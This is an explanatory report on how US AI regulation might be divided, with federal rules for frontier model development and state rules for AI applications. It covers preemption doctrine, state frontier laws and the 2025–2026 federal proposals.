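# Dividing AI regulation between Washington and the states: frontier models and their applications

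## What does it mean to divide AI regulation by layer?

In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures can both regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and as of early December 2026 no federal statute settled which of them should regulate what. Several proposals would divide that authority by stage of the supply chain. The federal government would regulate how companies build AI models, while the states would regulate how businesses, public bodies and individuals offer and use products made from those models.

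An AI model is a set of trained numerical weights that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. To make it into a product, someone has to put it behind an interface, write standing instructions for it, screen its inputs and outputs, and give people accounts. The result is a system, or application. A layer is one stage in the supply of AI: training a model, adapting it, building a product on it, or using the product. The stages are separable partly because one model can support many products. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, give this as one reason why the development of large general-purpose models forms a national market, while many uses of AI fall in areas that states have long regulated.

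### One chatbot, four parties

Suppose company A trains a general model, company B fine-tunes it and sells a tutoring chatbot, a school district adopts the chatbot, and a pupil uses it for algebra homework.

Company A chooses the training data and method, and so determines the original weights. It decides which kinds of requests to train the model to refuse, how to test the model, and whether and how to release it. If A publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and retrain them, and A cannot recall the copies. If A keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, it can monitor traffic for misuse, run its own filters, switch to a newer version, or cut off a customer.

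Company B wants a patient math tutor. It fine-tunes A's model, which means training it further on, say, several thousand tutoring conversations, and this changes the weights. If A keeps its model closed, B typically sends the conversations to A, which trains the model on its own computers and never gives B the new weights. Most of B's work doesn't change the weights. B writes the instructions that accompany every conversation, such as one to offer hints before answers, and adds filters that block certain messages to or from the model. It also decides who may sign up and at what age, what the service stores, and whether a teacher can read the transcripts.

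The school district decides whether to use the chatbot, and in which grades and subjects. It can switch off features that B has made optional, insist on contract terms about pupils' data, and drop the chatbot at the end of the year. It cannot change the model's weights or, usually, B's instructions. The pupil has the least control, choosing what to type, how far to trust the answer, and whether to hand it in. A determined pupil may also find wording that gets past the filters, which neither company intended.

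A government can impose a rule at any of these points. It could require A to test the model for dangerous abilities before release, require B to tell pupils that they are talking to a machine, or require the district to get a parent's consent. If regulation were divided by layer, Washington would decide whether to require testing, while a state could require disclosure and consent. B's fine-tuning is hard to assign to one layer because B is both altering a model and making a product.

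### How American law shares power

The Constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce among the states. The states hold the police power, which is the general power to govern, including by protecting public health, safety and welfare. No formula determines which government should take a given task, but Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, suggests as a rule of thumb that the states' case is strongest on purely local matters of health and safety, and the federal case on interstate commerce and national security. A chatbot that a company sells in forty states and a child uses in a classroom involves both interstate commerce and local health and safety.

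When valid federal law conflicts with state law, federal law prevails, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes it "the supreme Law of the Land". This displacement of state law is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, describes several ways it happens.

In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that it overrides state law. The federal pesticide law, for instance, forbids states to impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Supreme Court applied those words in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). A Missouri jury had awarded John Durnell more than $1 million on the theory that the maker of the weedkiller Roundup should have warned of a cancer risk. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without such a warning, and federal rules required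 the company to use the approved label. The Court held that the state could not require a different label through a lawsuit.

Hjelmaas reports in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that the vote was 7–2. In dissent, Justice Jackson found the federal requirement in the statute's general ban on misleading or inadequate labels, and argued that Missouri law merely matched it. Justice Thomas joined the majority but, in an opinion no other justice signed, doubted that the commerce power supports the pesticide statute at all. The case matters for AI because an express preemption clause can block damages suits as well as state statutes, and because a court has to work out exactly what federal law requires before it can tell what a state has added.

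Field preemption needs no such clause. Courts infer that Congress has taken over a whole subject because federal regulation of it is so pervasive or the federal interest in it is so dominant. Nuclear safety is a standard example, but even that field has limits. California could make new nuclear plants wait for a state finding on the storage and disposal of spent fuel because its concern was economic, not radiation safety.

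Conflict preemption displaces only the state rules that clash with federal ones. Sometimes it is impossible to obey both. The Supreme Court's example is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7 percent oil alongside a state ban on avocados with less than 8 percent. In other cases people can obey both, but the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The Court found such an obstacle in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), where it blocked state damages claims over car safety.

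A preemptive federal rule may be a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, or a floor, which sets a minimum that states may exceed. Federal meat inspection law is a ceiling, so California could not add its own requirements for slaughterhouses, even though they could comply with both sets of rules. The federal law on electronic fund transfers is a floor, because it leaves in place state laws that protect consumers more.

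Congress often adds a savings clause, which lists state laws that it means to leave in force. The federal boat safety statute has one, under which a company that meets the federal rules can still be liable at common law, the law that judges develop case by case. That clause was one reason the Supreme Court let damages claims over boat safety go ahead. But savings clauses can protect state law less than they seem to. In *Geier*, the Court found implied preemption even though the car safety statute contained very similar words.

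Many AI proposals would preserve laws of general applicability, which apply to everyone rather than singling out AI, such as laws against fraud. Courts already give such laws some protection in field preemption cases. In *Oneok v. Learjet* (2015), state antitrust claims against gas pipelines survived partly because the antitrust law covered all businesses.

Judges also sometimes start from a presumption against preemption, which means they do not read a federal statute as displacing the states' historic police powers unless Congress clearly meant it to. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court invoked the presumption when it allowed state claims over drug labels, even though the federal government had regulated those labels for more than a century. Adkins and colleagues say the Court has used the presumption inconsistently. A 2016 decision suggested that it does not apply where a statute has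 an express preemption clause, and lower courts have since split on that question. The presumption therefore may not protect state AI laws from a vaguely worded preemption clause.

### Which government, or which activity?

The simplest proposal would let only the federal government make special rules for developing models, while states could still make rules for their use. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, takes this approach to development. It recommends that Congress forbid states to regulate AI development, on the ground that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with foreign policy and national security implications. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers over data centers, and control of their own use of AI. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion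 draft from June, would likewise preempt state laws that specifically target model development but not those on use or deployment, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

Actual proposals are more complicated than the simple form. The White House would take regulation of development away from the states, but it would also limit how they regulate use. States could not unduly burden the use of AI for activity that would be lawful without it, and they could not penalize a developer for a third party's unlawful conduct involving its model. If a swindler used B's tutor to write scam messages, a state could prosecute the swindler but not penalize company A for the swindler's crime. Washington would also regulate some uses itself. In the same recommendations, the White House asks Congress for age checks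 on AI services that minors are likely to use, which would likely include a tutoring chatbot.

People often confuse dividing regulation by layer with a different slogan, "regulate use, not development". Matt Perault, who writes on policy for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), set out that position in January 2025 in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), which addressed both Congress and state legislatures. He pointed out that lawmakers put no burdens on TCP/IP, the basic protocol of the internet, and that the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer without dictating how hammers are made. He argued that existing laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade practices already cover most harmful conduct, and that compliance duties for model builders would burden startups most.

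The history is selective, because federal law does regulate how companies make cars, boats and medical devices, and several of the preemption cases above arose from that kind of law. But the slogan is coherent. It differs from a division by layer in that it concerns which activity governments should regulate, rather than which government does the regulating. Under the slogan, company A would owe no special duties for the way it trains its model, though it would still be subject to the general law like any other business. Under a division by layer, A could face heavy duties, but only from Washington.

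The two views are compatible, and Perault appears to hold both. *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault, 2025), published eight days after the first piece, would have the federal government take on any laws about the "design, construction, and performance" of models, while states continued to enforce their existing law. It closes by again urging that regulation focus on use rather than development. a16z's undated *Who regulates AI* combines the two ideas, arguing that rules on use protect people, while rules on the technology reshape a national market and so become a national question. Together, the two positions imply that only Washington may regulate development and that it should do so sparingly.

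Congress has created such a gap before. As Bullock recounts, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped the states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services while cutting back federal regulation of the same things. It is less clear how freely Congress could do this for AI. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may regulate private parties but may not give orders to states. Fu and Phillips-Robins take this to mean that a bar on state law must come with a federal scheme regulating the companies. Adkins and colleagues describe a lighter condition, under which the bar must give private parties a right or place a restriction on them. The airline statute met this condition because it gave carriers a federal right to operate subject only to federal constraints. On that account, Congress could probably leave AI development almost unregulated if it framed the gap as a freedom for developers.

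It would be unusual, though. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress typically replaces the state laws it preempts with a federal rule, and Bullock stresses that the airline clause left most state law about aviation untouched. Whether a bill divides regulation or mostly abolishes it therefore depends on the federal rules it includes. The Great American AI Act draft pairs its preemption clause with reporting and audit duties for the largest developers. The White House opposes any new federal rulemaking body for AI and prefers existing agencies and industry-led standards.

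The first of two remaining questions is whether the split is desirable. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development, while *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) argues that Washington and the states should share authority, with room for local experiment. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who released the Great American AI Act draft with Trahan, told Route Fifty that the federal government must "go first and define where the lanes are" (*AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says*, 2026).

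It is also unclear whether anyone can define the boundary between the layers. For example, a state law might prohibit tutoring chatbots from coaching children in self-harm. This law regulates a product, and it binds company B, which built its chatbot on company A's model. But if B's filters and instructions are not enough, B can comply only by retraining the model or getting A to retrain it, so the state is in effect regulating model development.

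## Why give model development to Washington and uses to the states?

People who favor the split disagree about how much regulation AI needs. The White House and a16z want little regulation from any government, while Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, would start with federal transparency rules for companies that train large models. They agree, though, that a state's rules about training affect people far outside the state and that its rules about use mostly don't.

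### One training run for the whole country

Each training run for an AI company's main model costs millions of dollars, if not billions, and produces a single model for the whole country. Frazier (2025), in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, bases the case for the split on this. A California rule about training changes the model that people in Ohio use, even though they can't vote in California. A school district's policy on when teachers may use AI doesn't change the model and binds only that district's schools.

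Chilson (2026), who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, warns in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* that several states could impose different duties on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The strictest state's rules could then become the national standard, even though nobody outside that state had voted for them. The libertarian Cato Institute fears that a company might withhold a product from the entire country to avoid breaking one state's law.

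Fu and Phillips-Robins reach a similar conclusion through economics. Under the theory they use, a task should go to the most local government that can manage it and that bears the full effects of its own policy. A large model is expensive to build but fairly cheap to provide to each additional customer, so developers gain from selling one model everywhere. A state that regulates how they build it has little reason to consider the costs to the other forty-nine.

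But chatbots are national products too. a16z's own example of a harmful patchwork is a product rather than a model. Perault asks readers to imagine a messaging service that works one way in Florida and another in California, and that changes when its user crosses a state line. If that is a good reason to keep states out, it applies to most consumer software, including company B's tutor, and does not support drawing a line between models and uses.

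Defenders of the line can answer that a product is much easier to vary by state than a model. Chilson's later reply to one of Bullock's essays, *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, lists ways a chatbot operator could comply with a state child-safety law without retraining a model, such as account settings, standing instructions, output filters, parental controls and human review. Company B could use these for pupils in one state and not in another.

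That answer is only partly right. B may decide that it is cheaper to give every pupil the strictest state's version, in which case a rule about products would spread across the country just as a rule about training would. Rules on developers also vary in how much they affect other states. If a state forbids a kind of training data, it changes the model for everyone. If it requires the developer to publish a safety plan, people in other states can read the plan, but the model they use stays the same.

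To deal with national products, a draft bill accompanying Frazier's essay would reserve to Washington the design and training of AI systems and their distribution for general availability. States would keep authority over the application of AI to particular activities within their borders, along with most fine-tuning for local purposes. The bar on state law would last three years, and a state could seek a waiver if its policy would not affect other states. A state could still regulate how an AI tutor is used in its classrooms, but it might lose much of its control over the company that sells the tutor nationwide.

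### Security, and the staff to regulate

The White House's other reason, foreign policy and national security, is partly about competition with other countries. Perault observes that nobody left the space race to Texas or California, and argues that if American companies use their engineers' time to comply with state laws, customers will turn to foreign models such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It is also about safety, since a model that helps someone make a biological weapon threatens the whole country. Fu and Phillips-Robins point out that the federal government already employs the scientists and security specialists who understand such threats. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, evaluates models for these dangers.

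Events in 2026 strengthened the argument. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, recounts that in April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. On June 12 the administration used its export control powers, which no state has, to bar foreign nationals from accessing a related model, Fable 5. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the public.

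But the administration did this without displacing any state law. Security is a good reason for Congress to regulate dangerous models, but showing that states must stop takes a further argument, such as that a state might demand that a developer publish test results a federal agency wanted to keep secret, or ban a release that Washington had approved. Current state laws don't obviously create the first problem. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state, European and voluntary rules for frontier models, notes that developers may redact the safety plans they have to publish. The competition argument depends on the evidence of what state rules cost developers.

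Bullock's more concrete reason for a federal role is that regulating frontier AI takes staff and legal powers that states lack. He thinks serious regulation may become necessary within ten years, possibly within two. Agencies need years to learn a difficult technical job, so he wants Washington to begin now.

Bullock uses Illinois as his example. Its new frontier law requires the largest developers to hire outside auditors, who must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The law gives no state agency explicit power to define those terms, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete by giving their customers as little trouble as possible. He thinks the drafters did good work, and he attributes the problem to Illinois being unable to run a complex technical program for companies based in other states.

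Under the Great American AI Act draft, by contrast, CAISI would license auditors, revoke licenses, write conflict-of-interest rules and set the minimum content of an audit. Bullock finds a similar weakness in California's transparency law. Elon Musk's xAI complies by publishing a cursory safety framework, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one, whereas the draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum standard of quality.

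Fu and Phillips-Robins cite two precedents for concentrating expertise in this way: the Food and Drug Administration, which has thousands of scientists, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. They add that critics accuse both agencies of slowing innovation far more than safety requires. A single regulator can become a bottleneck, which is a risk to consider when companies ask for one.

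A federal agency's ability to regulate is of no use if Congress never gives it the job or its leaders don't want to do it. Congress had enacted no audit or transparency law for frontier developers by early December 2026. Bullock himself doubts that the Commerce Department would prioritize audits under Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety. The White House's opposition to any new rulemaking body for AI also conflicts with this argument, since CAISI's new role would be to write rules. Bullock replies that the legal powers would still be available when an administration wanted to use them.

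He does not conclude that the states should stop regulating. He would gladly trade the existing state laws on audits, transparency and incident reports for stronger federal versions. But he opposes the draft's broader bar, which would last three years and also block laws that no state has written yet. He expects the risks to grow over those years, and states have found such laws far easier to pass than Congress has, so the country could be stuck with the rules of 2026. The capacity argument therefore supports creating a federal regulator, but its best-known advocate does not think it supports giving that regulator sole authority.

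State legislators and consumer groups put more weight on Congress's record. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) argues that state legislators learned from Congress's long failure to pass a privacy law that waiting for Washington meant having no safeguards. Alvarez also blames industry for the patchwork of state laws, because the companies that complain about it were often the first to oppose federal privacy bills that would have replaced those laws. She wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed.

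Bahner, Elkins and Priestley, legislators from Minnesota and Vermont, make the case in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*. They cite a poll in which 82 percent of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI. The poll is good evidence that voters want regulation, but hardly shows that they want it from the states.

Other critics object to the split itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) grants that the split has "some intuitive appeal". But the group says the developer does all the core safety work, so a state that could regulate only deployers would often be making demands of companies that cannot fix a biased or dangerous model.

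### Local uses and local experiments

States run schools and police forces and license doctors, and their officials know local conditions. Frazier would leave regulation of AI use in these areas to the states, partly so that they can try different policies. One school district could keep chatbots out of the early grades while its neighbor allowed them, and both could compare results. Frazier cites Justice Louis Brandeis, who welcomed state experiments that carried no "risk to the rest of the nation", and argues that rules on local use meet that condition while rules on training do not.

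Frazier is less impressed by how states experiment in practice. An experiment needs a hypothesis, data and analysis of the results, and most state laws have none of these, nor an expiry date. Frazier proposes that states set measurable goals and expiry dates for their laws, that Washington offer funding or technical help to states that do so, and that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology collect the findings.

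Fu and Phillips-Robins would likewise leave housing and insurance largely to the states, whose regulators already understand the local markets. The Cato Institute would leave the states much less, because it considers AI almost always a matter of interstate commerce. Its examples of proper state action are modest. States could set safeguards for their own governments' use of AI and update their laws to make clear that a wrongdoer cannot blame the AI. A state law on commercial chatbots would fit comfortably within Frazier's idea of local experiment only if its effects stayed local, and it would hardly fit Cato's view at all.

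States have also learned useful things by legislating on developers, and the split would stop them from doing so. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model completely. The governor vetoed it, and the state enacted a lighter transparency law in 2025. CSIS calls the states test beds and finds that elsewhere, too, the most demanding proposals failed while those closest to industry practice became law. According to Bullock, a draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, copies some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from California's law.

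Frazier's condition still counts against state rules on how to train models, because a mistake in those rules would affect every user in the country, but it counts much less against a duty to publish. Fu and Phillips-Robins think transparency is a natural place for federal law to begin, but they accept that state experiments with it may be valuable for now.

### What does the patchwork cost?

Most state AI bills never become law, though supporters of preemption often cite the number of bills. In March 2026 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, spoke of 1,200 bills and of fifty states going in fifty directions. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from the tracking service MultiState, counted 1,208 state AI bills in 2025, of which 144 became law, up from 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) gives New York University's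 count of 159 laws in 2025 and another 109 by July 1, 2026, down from 121 at the same point in 2025. Trackers disagree about what makes a law an AI law, and none of these totals shows how many of the laws an AI company has to obey.

*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) examined 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 that deal with AI in some way and found that only 33, from 12 states, contained rules specific to developers or deployers. Many of the 276 appropriate money, for example to teach AI at public universities, or extend existing criminal law to AI-generated images of child abuse. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* counted 27 laws in 14 states over the same years with direct or indirect implications for private developers and deployers.

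Even fewer state AI laws regulate how models are made. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies frontier oversight laws in three states, California, New York and Illinois. Babwah Brennen reports that Connecticut has enacted whistleblower protection for frontier developers' employees but none of the other duties. Chilson's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* adds part of a California law on documenting training data and some of that state's privacy rules on automated decisions. Bullock would add several more laws because he thinks courts would read the word "development" broadly. On either Chilson's or Bullock's count, these laws are a small share of state AI law.

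The three frontier laws are also much alike. All of them require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, plan how to reduce them, and publish the plan. Bullock calls their transparency provisions substantially identical. CSIS records differences in areas such as whistleblower protection, how quickly a company must report an incident, and outside audits, which only Illinois requires. A company that has written its safety plan for California has already done most of the work for New York.

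When Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote in September 2025 that the feared chaos of conflicting state laws "has not materialized", no state had enacted a frontier law. Colorado was the worrying outlier, with a 2024 act that put extensive duties on developers of systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. Since they wrote, three states have passed frontier laws with similar text, and Colorado has replaced its act with a milder one. The evidence so far is that state laws on model development are converging.

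It might not last. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from Engine, a group that speaks for startups, describes a state measure that would treat core training decisions for conversational AI as a felony. All the counts are limited because one such law could matter more to a developer than a hundred budget items.

State laws are diverging more on products. California and New York enacted laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and by July 2026 another 14 states had enacted similar ones, according to Babwah Brennen. Most require warnings that the chatbot is not human and some protection against self-harm, but Republican-backed bills tend to include stronger age verification and more parental control. Under a division by layer, states would keep most or all of these laws. A company that finds fifty sets of rules expensive would therefore save little if Congress preempted only the rules on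 model development. If the cost argument is right, it supports preempting state law on products as well, which is closer to Cato's position than to a division by layer.

It is hard to establish how much developers spend to comply with a state frontier law. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) offers two figures on the cost of regulation, but neither measures this. One is a California fiscal estimate that a bill on automated decisions could cost local government agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The other comes from a study of Europe's privacy law, after which small companies' profits fell by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent.

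The European study offers some support for a16z's main complaint, that compliance hurts small firms most because they have few lawyers and no engineers to spare. The complaint is weak against the frontier laws, because California and New York confine their main duties to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts nearly every startup. It has more force against laws on chatbots or automated decisions, which can apply to a small company that has never trained a model.

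### Do the states already lack this power?

Perault and Ramaswamy have another answer to the claim that states must act because Congress has not. They say that Congress does not give its powers to the states by staying silent. They are relying on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It bars states from interfering too much with that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memorandum for an industry group, sets out the same principle.

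The dormant Commerce Clause doctrine bars states from favoring their own businesses over outsiders, which few AI laws do. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Courts have sometimes struck down state laws for controlling business conducted wholly outside the state, too. Until 2023, a state rule on training AI models looked vulnerable on the last two grounds.

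That year the Supreme Court decided *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, even if the farm was in another state, as nearly all were. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. The Court found no such general rule in its precedents. Many ordinary state laws affect people in other states, and that alone does not make them unconstitutional.

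The producers also lost under *Pike*, but the justices divided. Justice Gorsuch wrote in the lead opinion that a producer could raise all its pigs to California's standard, set some aside for California, or stop selling there, and that the Constitution did not protect its preferred way of working. Three justices would have abandoned the *Pike* test, while six wanted to keep it. Chief Justice Roberts and three others thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden and would have let their case continue. The test survived, but a plaintiff now needs to show more than high compliance costs to win under it.

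Frazier thinks AI differs from pork on the point that mattered, because a farmer can keep one barn to California's standard and run the others as before, but a lab cannot apply a state's standard to only part of a training run. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* makes the related argument that AI is tied to interstate commerce far more closely than the products of the farming and industrial ages were.

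The distinction is fair, but it removes only one of the choices Gorsuch listed. Company A keeps its model on its own servers, so it could still refuse customers in California, though losing that market would hurt, as it would have hurt the pork producers. A developer that publishes its weights can only forbid people in a state to use the model, and Perault and Ramaswamy note that users could easily get around the ban. Frazier's point also matters only where a state law requires changes to the model, and the frontier laws mostly require plans and reports.

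Plaintiffs may do better against a law that reaches companies with no business in the state. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on insulin prices because it controlled sales between manufacturers and wholesalers outside Minnesota whenever the insulin ended up with a Minnesotan. Perault and Ramaswamy see a similar flaw in the California bill on automated decisions, which had no language limiting it to models developed or sold in California. A legislature can avoid this flaw by drafting more carefully. The broadest theory is that the Constitution forbids any state law with effects beyond the state's borders. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) concedes that this theory has won few adherents, though it defends a narrower limit.

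A challenger would also need evidence. The pork producers lost even though their case involved added costs of $290 million to $348 million. a16z's *The Evidence Gap* urges policymakers to build a better record of the burdens and benefits of state AI laws for judges to weigh. It notes that xAI had sued over Colorado's original act, partly on dormant Commerce Clause grounds. The Justice Department also has a task force for bringing such challenges, under a December 2025 executive order.

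Courts would have to review the state laws one at a time. Congress could settle the matter with a statute, because the doctrine applies only where Congress has not legislated, and Congress may either take a power from the states or expressly let them use it. Writing for Cato, Huddleston (2026) argues in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?* that the Constitution makes any national AI policy Congress's job. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market group, expects preemption to require a compromise between the two parties.

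## How has the federal government tried to draw the line so far?

In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried twice and failed to stop the states from regulating almost any kind of AI. Proposals aimed at state rules on model development came later, partly to win over people who had opposed the broader ban. The White House put forward one version in March 2026, and a bipartisan group of six House members released another in June. Meanwhile the administration used its existing powers against state laws, including some that have little to do with how companies build models.

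### From all AI laws to model development

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped the states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The moratorium covered AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, so a state could not have enforced a rule on training data or on hiring software. It exempted laws of general applicability. The House proposed no federal rules to replace the state ones.

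Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need sixty votes. But the provisions of such a bill must affect federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state laws does neither. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, got around this by tying the moratorium to federal money for broadband. According to *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025), a state would have risked its broadband funds under the final drafts only if it accepted a share of an extra $500 million.

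In late June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to cut the moratorium from ten years to five. They also exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics replied that any law that imposes real duties burdens somebody, so the condition could undo the exemptions. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal after the deal collapsed.

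In November, House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, and President Trump urged them to do so. That attempt also failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026).

Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. An executive order instructs federal agencies but generally cannot override state law. This one, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed several agencies to act against "onerous" state AI laws and White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

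Under Section 8 of the order, the advisers could not propose that the bill preempt otherwise lawful state AI laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. They could also exempt "other topics as shall be determined", which left room to bargain.

None of this separates building a model from using one. Section 8 sorts state laws by subject, and a child-safety law would qualify whether it applied to company A's training or company B's tutoring chatbot. The section also restricts only the proposed bill, so it does not stop the Justice Department from challenging a state child-safety law in court.

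The White House drew a line between AI development and use in the recommendations it sent Congress on March 20, 2026. It recommended barring states from regulating development, with no exception for light or sensible rules. States would have more room to regulate use, but they should not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything "lawful if performed without AI", or penalize "AI developers" for a third party's unlawful conduct.

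The clause on use depends on how courts would read "unduly", much as the 2025 compromise depended on "undue or disproportionate". Human tutoring is lawful, so if a state made AI tutors register with its education department, company B could argue that the burden was undue. The clause on third parties is also unclear, because the White House did not define "AI developers". If a pupil used the tutor to harass a classmate, company B, which fine-tuned A's model, might claim the same protection as A.

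The recommendations also seem to protect fewer child-safety laws than the December order did. Section 8 of the order would have spared any lawful state AI law on child safety. In March the White House asked Congress to spare "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A law on companion chatbots singles out AI, so it isn't generally applicable in the usual sense. Elsewhere in the recommendations the White House mentions "particular laws to protect children", but a state legislator couldn't tell whether that includes chatbot laws.

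The administration wanted Congress to enact its framework by the end of 2026, as the law firm Proskauer reports in *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*. Congress had not done so by early December.

Sen. Marsha Blackburn published her own draft, nearly 300 pages long, two days before the White House released its recommendations. She had objected to limiting state regulation without replacing it with federal protections, and her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts her approach with "AI amnesty". Her draft would put a duty of care on AI developers, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). The draft also incorporates earlier bills on children's safety and digital replicas, and after two years it would repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites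 from liability for what their users post.

In return, Blackburn's bill would preempt some state law, but apparently not much. According to the National Law Review, an earlier outline would have displaced state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk and most state rules on digital replicas, but kept generally applicable law, including the common law. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) warns companies not to retire their state compliance programs yet, because the savings clause in the March text may preserve many state laws on bias audits and transparency.

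Blackburn's plan had narrower preemption and far heavier federal regulation than the White House's. Many House Democrats did not want to trade state authority for federal regulation. In the same week, some of them introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, which would protect the states' power to pass AI laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

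### The bargain in the Great American AI Act

In early June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, joined by two more members from each party, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. It would bar only state laws on model development, for three years. Leaving out the White House's separate limits on how states regulate AI use made the draft easier for Democrats to support.

The Democrats also obtained federal duties that the White House had not proposed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* lists the main ones. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and outside auditors would check twice a year that they followed it. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident and 24 hours to report an imminent risk. Violations could cost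 them up to $1 million a day. The states would lose the power to write these rules, but their attorneys general could enforce the federal standards and opt in to receive the safety reports.

CAISI would get $100 million a year for three years. Its authority and the bar on state law would both expire three years after enactment, so each party would lose something if Congress failed to renew the deal.

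The two lead sponsors presented this bargain differently. Obernolte emphasized innovation and American leadership, while Trahan spoke first of threats to security, safety and jobs. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call points out that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Her office probably chose the softer word because she had already faced considerable opposition over preemption. In the week of the release, Americans for Responsible Innovation began advertising in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, against what it called a ban on state AI legislation.

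The group's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, welcomed the bill's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it did too little for child safety and consumers to justify any preemption. NetChoice, an industry group, generally supported the effort but objected to the audits, which it said could expose trade secrets.

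Both parties were divided. The Democrats behind the GUARDRAILS Act wanted to protect state authority, while three of their colleagues were offering to give up part of it. Some Republicans wanted broad preemption with few federal duties, but others, like Blackburn, wanted federal protections first. The draft's sponsors were trying to find a majority between these groups, but it had not become law by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, which should help a bill with federal duties for developers, though any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

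### What the administration did without a statute

Most of the December order relied on a list of onerous state AI laws. Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 11, to publish an evaluation identifying them. States with laws on the list were to lose access to some broadband money, and the Justice Department could use the list to choose laws to challenge. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have 90 days from publication to begin considering a federal reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

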